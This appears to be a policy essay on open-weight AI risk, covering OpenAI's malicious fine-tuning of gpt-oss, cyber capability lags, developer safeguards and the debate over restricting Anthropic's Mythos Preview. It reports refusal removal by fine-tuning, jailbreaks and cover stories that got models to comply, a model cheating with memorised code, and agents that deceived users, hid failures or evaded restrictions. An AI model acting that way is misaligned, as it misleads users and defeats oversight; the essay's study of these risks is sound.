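Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, using a method called malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests, which shows little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

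The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model's general abilities did not decline.

They then trained it in each dangerous subject. For biology, they taught it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions, including some on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they gave it a set of hacking tools and 264 capture-the-flag challenges to solve.

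They compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both subjects. In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to stand in for a successful jailbreak. They also compared the result with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
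|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge relevant to bioweapons | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |
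| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not advance the frontier, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open-weight models may have overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm. The other models might have performed as well with the same training.

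The study may still underestimate what a determined attacker could do. The training set for hacking contained no real zero-days, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The filtering seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues got much better protection by removing nearly everything on the subject, which suggests that removing half is not enough.

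The cyber result has held up least well. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss on cyber tasks, mostly because the model managed its time poorly, misused its tools and stopped too early. A year later, Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and later-stage training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined, but its result shows that a published base model can have considerable ability that its first release did not reveal.

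Wallace and colleagues also see a danger in judging each release by how much it adds to existing models. A series of open-weight models, each only slightly more capable than the last, can still reach the High or Critical level.

### The distance to the best closed models

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well and counting the months between the two releases. The research institute Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. This figure is for general ability, and estimates for cybersecurity vary more.

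| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The third estimate comes from The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and the last comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

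AISI's range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on long attacks must have been more than seven months.

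AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests, so a four-month lag in hacking is not evidence of the same lag in biology.

In one test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which had come out four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could be chance. Long attacks are still harder for open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Irregular later found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks. In similar but not identical tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra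 completed 9 of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

Some of these scores may overstate how capable the open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. One cause could be that models recall material from their training. When the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models do this too, so it affects the measured gap only if open-weight models depend on it more.

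The lag in months also doesn't account for limits on who could use the closed model. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, and the public versions of its successors block exploit writing. For most people, GLM-5.3 may be the first model of roughly this ability that will write exploits. Epoch AI tested it on security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

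### What the developers tested and disclosed

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In CAISI's own tests, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so these results do not cover any filters on Z.ai's own service.

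Z.ai was more open and more careful with GLM-5.3. In the model card, it acknowledges that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and reports scores on three cyber tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and Fable 5 scored 83.8%, a difference too small to mean much. GLM-5.3 scored well below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the other two tests, which involve writing exploits. The card includes no results on biology or refusals, and it doesn't describe any attempt to fine-tune the model for harm, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

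Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks in August while it ran more safety tests. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar programmes, but Z.ai's restrictions ended when it released the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model after that.

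Two weeks gives defenders little time, since the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took about that long to patch on average. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in Linux, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. That help continues after the release, when attackers also have access to the same model.

The extra work on safeguards did little to stop attackers who lied about their purpose. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests but complied with 64% of them when they came with a cover story, according to Realtid. The model refused no requests in Irregular's simulated attacks.

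Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with a technical report and its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can give the company grounds to sue a business that breaks it, but is unlikely to deter a criminal. In AISI and CAISI's tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly those that involved analysing compiled programs, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

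### Evidence of harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The original developers cannot disable the modified copies. This shows that people will alter open-weight models to commit serious crimes and that the altered models spread. It is poor evidence about biological weapons or advanced hacking, because this harm did not require an especially capable model.

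Evidence about hacking is much thinner. In August, researchers at the cybersecurity company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. An agent is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. Because an open-source agent can run on a closed model, the attack is not clear evidence that open weights made a difference.

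The best-documented attack, an espionage campaign by the group GTG-1002, involved a closed model. Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign because it had the group's conversations with Claude. If the group had used a downloaded model, the victims might have noticed the break-ins, but nobody outside the group would have had the conversations. Investigators can examine an abusive image directly, but a stolen database usually carries no sign of which model, if any, was used to steal it.

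Closed models with weak safeguards fall in between. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 show that the model would be easy to misuse, but they aren't evidence that anyone has misused it. Developers of such models can keep records of their use, but a company that spends little on safeguards may also spend little on looking for abuse, or publish less of what it finds.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that attackers use a model in *k* serious campaigns in a year, and that each has an independent chance *q* of leading to a public report that names the model. The chance of no report at all is:

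P = (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose there are ten campaigns, each with a 50% chance of being reported. The chance of no reports is about 0.1%, so an absence of reports would be strong evidence that there had been fewer campaigns. If each campaign has only a 2% chance of being reported, ten campaigns would produce no reports about 82% of the time. These rates are invented, but the first is more like a closely monitored service and the second more like a downloaded model. Counts of published cases therefore can't be used to judge which kind of model does more harm.

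The same problem affects reports of models that misbehave on their own. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, as agents at American companies had. But OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records for such incidents, while an open-weight developer has no records of what its model does on other people's machines.

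The lack of reports is better evidence about the largest disasters, because an epidemic from an engineered virus or a long blackout would attract investigators whether or not anyone was monitoring the model. However, the investigators might never learn which model the attackers had used. GLM-5.3's weights had also been public for less than four months by December 2026, and a serious attacker could take longer than that to prepare.

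## The argument over restricting or releasing widely

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. By the end of the summer, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which wrote exploits for Chrome's V8 engine nearly as well as Mythos Preview did. Whether Anthropic was right to withhold its model depends largely on what defenders and attackers could do in the months between.

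The case for restriction depends on four claims, all of which critics have disputed. The model must make attackers meaningfully more capable, and they must be likely to use it before defenders have patched the flaws it can find. Restricting access must delay attackers more than defenders, and the delay must be long enough to matter.

### Does the model add anything?

Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. His paper *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small open-weight models recovered much of the analysis Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Many sceptics cited this as evidence that the new model was nothing special.

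*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by someone with a background in penetration testing, explains that AISLE gave the small models the relevant piece of code and hints about what to look for. All eight models then identified a simple flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. When another company, Semgrep, gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the right files without the hints, none found either flaw.

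Fort replied in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE's full system does far better than this small experiment, and sometimes better than Mythos Preview. That may be true, but a criminal would have to build a similar system to benefit.

The sceptics also point to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, in which Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is small, and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. In Firefox, which is much larger, Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, more than Mozilla had fixed in the previous 15 months.

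The evidence of uplift is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. In an Anthropic test using known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control using 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so using one or two. The two models were about equal on most general hacking tests. Mythos Preview would therefore have given an attacker who already had GPT-5.5 little extra help in breaking into a weak network, but a good deal in attacking a modern browser.

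### Would attackers get there first?

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) doubts that attackers would benefit most from a wide release. Defenders outnumber them, have far more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He also thinks that skilled attackers have less to gain from a new tool because they can already break into any organisation they choose. When he wrote in July, attackers had mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods such as phishing, and he saw no sign of the crisis that supporters of restriction had predicted.

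His point about skilled attackers is good, but it leaves out unskilled attackers, who have the most to gain. Outnumbering attackers also helps defenders less than it seems to, because every organisation has to install a patch, while an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, built a mathematical model of this race. The AI developer decides when each side gets a new model, and then an attacker and a defender work on the same flaw. The attacker has to find it and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test the patch and release it. Each side attempts one step a week. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the average times are:

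attacker = 1/κ(find) + 1/κ(exploit)

defender = 1/κ(find) + 1/κ(patch) + 1/κ(test) + 1

The final 1 in the defender's formula is the week needed to release the patch. With the values estimated for Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks and the defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks. The table applies the same formulas to four situations. A side without Mythos Preview uses Opus 4.6.

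| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Attacker only | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both attackers and defenders speeds up both but widens the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to about 3. On these estimates, it cuts the time to write an exploit by about 3.3 weeks, but the time to write and test a patch by only about 1.7. On average, the defender finishes a patch before the attacker finishes an exploit only if the defender alone has Mythos Preview. Users then have to install the patch, which the analysis estimates takes another nine weeks. When the analysis covers two software flaws, giving defenders the best length of head start reduces the frequency of attacks by only about a fifth.

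These numbers are more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. The calculation above leaves out attackers who work backwards from a patch to an exploit, although the full model includes them. Nobody has measured the weekly probabilities either, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from published test results. The growth of the attacker's lead depends entirely on those estimates. The model also assumes that repairing software and getting the repair to users takes more steps than attacking it, and this premise is better established.

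### Whom does a restriction delay?

Saxe's most important objection is that restrictions on closed models mainly affect honest people. He expects serious attackers to avoid services that monitor and ban them and use open-weight models instead, which they can retrain to be more dangerous. Defenders who follow the rules then have weaker tools, as Hugging Face's investigators did in July.

Attackers sometimes use closed models, however. The espionage group GTG-1002 ran its 2025 campaign on Claude even though Anthropic could monitor it, presumably because Claude was more useful than the alternatives. The more capable closed models are than open ones, the more reason attackers have to risk using them, and the more a restriction can achieve.

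Defenders may also manage without the best model. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes security companies that combine several models, including open-weight ones, in systems that search for flaws cheaply. If such systems are nearly as good as Mythos Preview, withholding it does defenders little harm, but it also does little to hold back attackers who can build such a system themselves.

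Saxe wants developers of closed models to offer their best cyber capabilities widely, but to monitor accounts and respond quickly to abuse. OpenAI took a similar position on 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, when it objected to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI shifting from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

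In the same announcement, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. An AFP report in The Standard describes that model and Mythos Preview as two restricted releases prompted by the same fear. OpenAI had said from the start that models trained to refuse less would need tighter controls, so it was consistent when it later limited GPT-5.5-Cyber and the strongest functions of Astra. But its objection to deciding centrally who gets access applied to less and less of what its best models could do. Even when identity checks are automated, OpenAI still makes that decision centrally because it writes the criteria.

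OpenAI shared Anthropic's main reason for caution. When it began its trusted access programme in February, OpenAI expected many companies to release models with strong cyber abilities soon, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. The two companies disagreed mostly about how many defenders to admit and how quickly. That gap had narrowed by October, when Anthropic began admitting individuals who passed an identity check.

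People outside these programmes may still benefit from them. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied independent researchers without access to Mythos Preview who search companies' software for flaws. Those who had previously worked only on software from Glasswing firms reported 57% fewer flaws in that software after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese companies. They seem to have moved to code that the model had not already searched. The shift was small in absolute terms, and part of the fall may be due to a decline that had already begun.

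### Was the head start long enough?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 63 days later, on 9 June. By coincidence, Landolt and colleagues assume, based on an industry average, that a finished patch also takes 63 days to reach every machine that needs it. On that assumption, vendors would have needed their patches ready on 7 April for all of those machines to be patched by 9 June.

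But 9 June is probably too early a date for the end of the head start. Fable 5 blocked exploit writing, so an attacker would have needed a good jailbreak to get the full ability. A better date is the release of GLM-5.3's weights, roughly 135 days after the Mythos announcement, which gave anyone access to a model that wrote exploits almost as well. Exploit writing therefore spread in less than five months, whereas Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had expected equivalent abilities to spread within six to eighteen months.

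How much protection a head start gives depends on when the patch is ready and how fast people install it. If they install it at a steady rate, the share of machines protected by the end is:

share = (H − p) / a

Here *H* is the head start in days, *p* is the day the patch is ready, and *a* is the number of days the patch takes to reach every machine. The share can't go below 0 or above 100%. Defenders are assumed to take a week to find and check a flaw. In the first two rows, the patch then takes 14 days, Anthropic's average for serious flaws. The seven days for automatic updates and the 90 days for a slow patch are also assumptions.

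| Type of software | Patch ready | Time to reach every machine | Protected by day 63 | Protected by day 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with automatic updates | Day 21 | 7 days | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary company software | Day 21 | 63 days | 67% | 100% |
| Volunteer project with a slow patch | Day 97 | 63 days | 0% | 60% |
| Software that nobody patches | Never | Never | 0% | 0% |

So the delay was long enough for browsers, and probably for much commercial software, but too short for many volunteer projects. The case in the last row is also common, since at least 61% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May still had no known patch in November. Defenders keep finding flaws throughout the head start, and the later they find one, the less time there is to write and install a patch. If a company found a flaw on day 100 and patched it in two weeks, only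 a third of its users would be safe by day 135.

The result depends most on when attackers catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. If GPT-5.5 is good enough for the attack, the head start ended before any patch in the table was ready. The April date may be right for attacks on small, weakly defended networks, though the public version of GPT-5.5 also had restrictions. The later date makes more sense for browser exploits, where GPT-5.5 was much weaker.

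The best length for a head start also depends on how many flaws a defender has to fix. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, it is 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 weeks for two, but real vendors had hundreds. The best length also shortens as delay costs the developer more, and the researchers had to choose that cost themselves because no public data exist. In 95% of their simulations for Mythos Preview, some head start was better than none, which supports having one more strongly than it supports any particular length.

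Their model has only one defender, who always gets access, whereas most defenders in 2026 did not have access. While attackers also lack the new model, an excluded defender is in the first row of the race table and is probably no worse off than under a public release. But if attackers steal the model or get an equivalent elsewhere, that defender is in the last row, about six weeks behind. Saxe's argument is strongest in that situation, which becomes more likely the longer a restriction lasts.

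Mosk provides the best evidence of what happened, comparing disclosures by the twelve launch partners and IBM with those of Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic does not allow to use its models. Relative to the Chinese companies, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. So the extra work did not overwhelm these firms, although it overwhelmed many volunteers. Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, but Mosk found no sign that those rules or their effects changed around the launch.

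The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change, so the drop does not show that the head start prevented attacks. Before the launch, the firms disclosed about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.9%. If disclosures rise by two-thirds and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1%.

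The study is therefore some evidence that publishing many more flaws did not lead to many more attacks, although the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate increase. It does not show that early access reduced attacks, but that effect might take longer to appear, because many of the exploits that attackers used in 2026 were probably ready before April. Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the patches, and installation is the slowest step in the calculation above.

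Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read commentary on AI models, judged the restriction before any of this evidence existed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) thought the risks were credible, partly because maintainers of Linux and curl had begun to receive many good AI-written reports. He accepted that he would have to wait for access himself, and thought this was reasonable if it gave trusted teams extra time. The later evidence mostly supports his view of the risk, but it also shows that many maintainers could not make full use of that time.

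Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that patching flaws weeks or months after they are reported cannot keep up with AI agents that attempt thousands of actions against a target. If that is right, a head start helps only when organisations also use it to make break-ins less damaging. Saxe's list of weaknesses to fix includes exposed administration pages, accounts with too many privileges and password-only logins, all of which organisations can fix without Mythos Preview.

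### Dependence on a few companies and countries

Some objections to restriction would remain even if the head start worked perfectly. A few companies, nearly all in the United States, decide who may use the most capable models. Gomes cites research showing that only 30 countries host public cloud services with the processors used for AI, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. Other countries have to rent access abroad or download a published model.

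Gomes expects people who lose legitimate access to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody can watch for abuse. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get around restrictions they find inconvenient. It is weaker evidence about the most dangerous abilities, because a banned exploit-writing model would be harder to get than a banned chatbot.

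Saxe worries instead about dependence on Chinese models. If American companies stop publishing strong open-weight models, he argues, more of the world's servers will run commands generated by Chinese ones. He considers this a far greater danger than the help that American open weights would give attackers. Aspen Digital reports that six of the seven best open models in early July were Chinese. But Saxe doesn't estimate either risk, and running a Chinese model on a company's own machines does not automatically give the Chinese government control of those machines. The company can also limit what the model can do.

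Restriction can also leave some countries' software less safe. Mosk compares Anthropic's policy to an export control, because Chinese and Russian firms had no access while mainly American ones fixed flaws in their products. People outside China also use Chinese routers and cameras, and criminals hack these devices and use networks of them to attack others. Anthropic may still have good reasons to exclude Chinese companies, which must report flaws to a government ministry within two days, but the exclusion makes everyone who uses their products less safe.

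These are good reasons to give more defenders access, including those in poorer countries, and to publish models whose dangers developers can limit. The case for publishing the weights of a model that writes browser exploits is weaker, because no country can withdraw them if that proves to be a mistake. Gomes accepts that open weights cannot offer independence without the risk of misuse. He proposes building controls into the chips that run the models, but much of today's hardware lacks them.

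### Does restriction serve the company?

In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, security expert Bruce Schneier called the Mythos announcement "very much a PR play". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing and compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters for $100 million to customers they choose (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He also accepted that some of the safety concerns were real.

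Most people in this argument have a commercial interest in it. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, Fort's company offers an alternative to Mythos, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that Schneier advises that company. These interests don't make any of them wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic. AISI's tests are more useful here because AISI does not sell models, and those tests supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos was a real advance.

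The charge about prices is harder to settle. A company can charge more for an ability that no competitor offers, and restricting access may increase its appeal. Mythos Preview was considerably more expensive to run than GPT-5.5, and the testing company XBOW thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes. But Anthropic began Glasswing by offering partners up to $100 million in usage credits, which is almost the opposite of selling them the bomb shelter in Altman's comparison. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and may have attracted customers who would pay later. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its best model, though it might have limited sales anyway if it was short of computing power.

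Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* makes a more careful version of the commercial argument. It accepts that Anthropic's caution over Mythos was justified and that the company sincerely believes its safety reasons, but points out that these reasons repeatedly lead to policies that help its business. Leading developers spend billions on models that competitors then imitate cheaply, partly by training on the models' answers, a practice called distillation. Limits on distillation protect Anthropic's revenue as well as its safeguards.

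Anthropic replies that a distilled copy could lack the original model's safeguards. This is reasonable, but it justifies limits on copying cyber and biology skills more easily than limits on copying how the model writes a business plan. Anthropic cannot completely separate these skills, because general reasoning contributes to all of them, so the same broad rule serves its commercial interest and fits its safety argument. Fable 5's limits on helping with AI development are harder to defend as safety measures, since Anthropic continues that work itself.

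Stratechery also suspected that storing customers' conversations for 30 days would eventually give Anthropic valuable training data. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule, which may reflect principle but could equally be a response to pressure from customers.

A developer's commercial motive is a good reason not to let the company be the only judge of whether its model is dangerous, though the motive does not prove the model dangerous or safe. The company can profit from exaggerating a danger to make its product seem impressive, or from understating one so that it can sell the product to everybody.

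### Why biology is different

A head start is useful in cybersecurity because finding a flaw also helps defenders fix it. Someone who learns that a file server doesn't check the length of a name knows roughly what the patch should do. In biology, by contrast, if a model finds a way to make a virus evade immunity, defenders may learn what to worry about, but they still have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people and manufacture it.

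COVID-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast, but regulators first authorised a fully tested one almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Vaccinating people then took many more months, and many poorer countries waited much longer. In the software calculation, a patch that takes eleven months protects nobody by day 63 or day 135. Defenders also cannot use a head start to prepare a specific vaccine for every virus that somebody might design, so much of the work would begin only after an attack.

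In biology, defenders would need a head start of years, and it would help only if governments used the time to build general defences, such as early detection, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production. Biology has no close equivalent to a programme like Glasswing, which restricts a model for a few months while companies repair their products. This is a reason to restrict the most dangerous biological abilities for much longer than the ability to find software flaws. It also makes publishing the weights of a model with those biological abilities a more serious decision, because the weights could be available for years before an adequate defence exists.

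It is less certain that AI helps biological attackers than that it helps hackers. An exploit can work as soon as a model writes it, while a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the 2025 trial with novices found no clear evidence that AI helped them finish the work. The case for restriction in biology therefore depends more on the scale of a possible epidemic, which could kill millions, than on proof that current models make one likely.

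Cyber restrictions affect a very large number of people, at least indirectly, because almost every organisation depends on software that needs defending. Far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, which makes it more practical to check them individually. But those people include vaccine developers, and a restriction that slowed them down for years would weaken the defence that takes longest to build.
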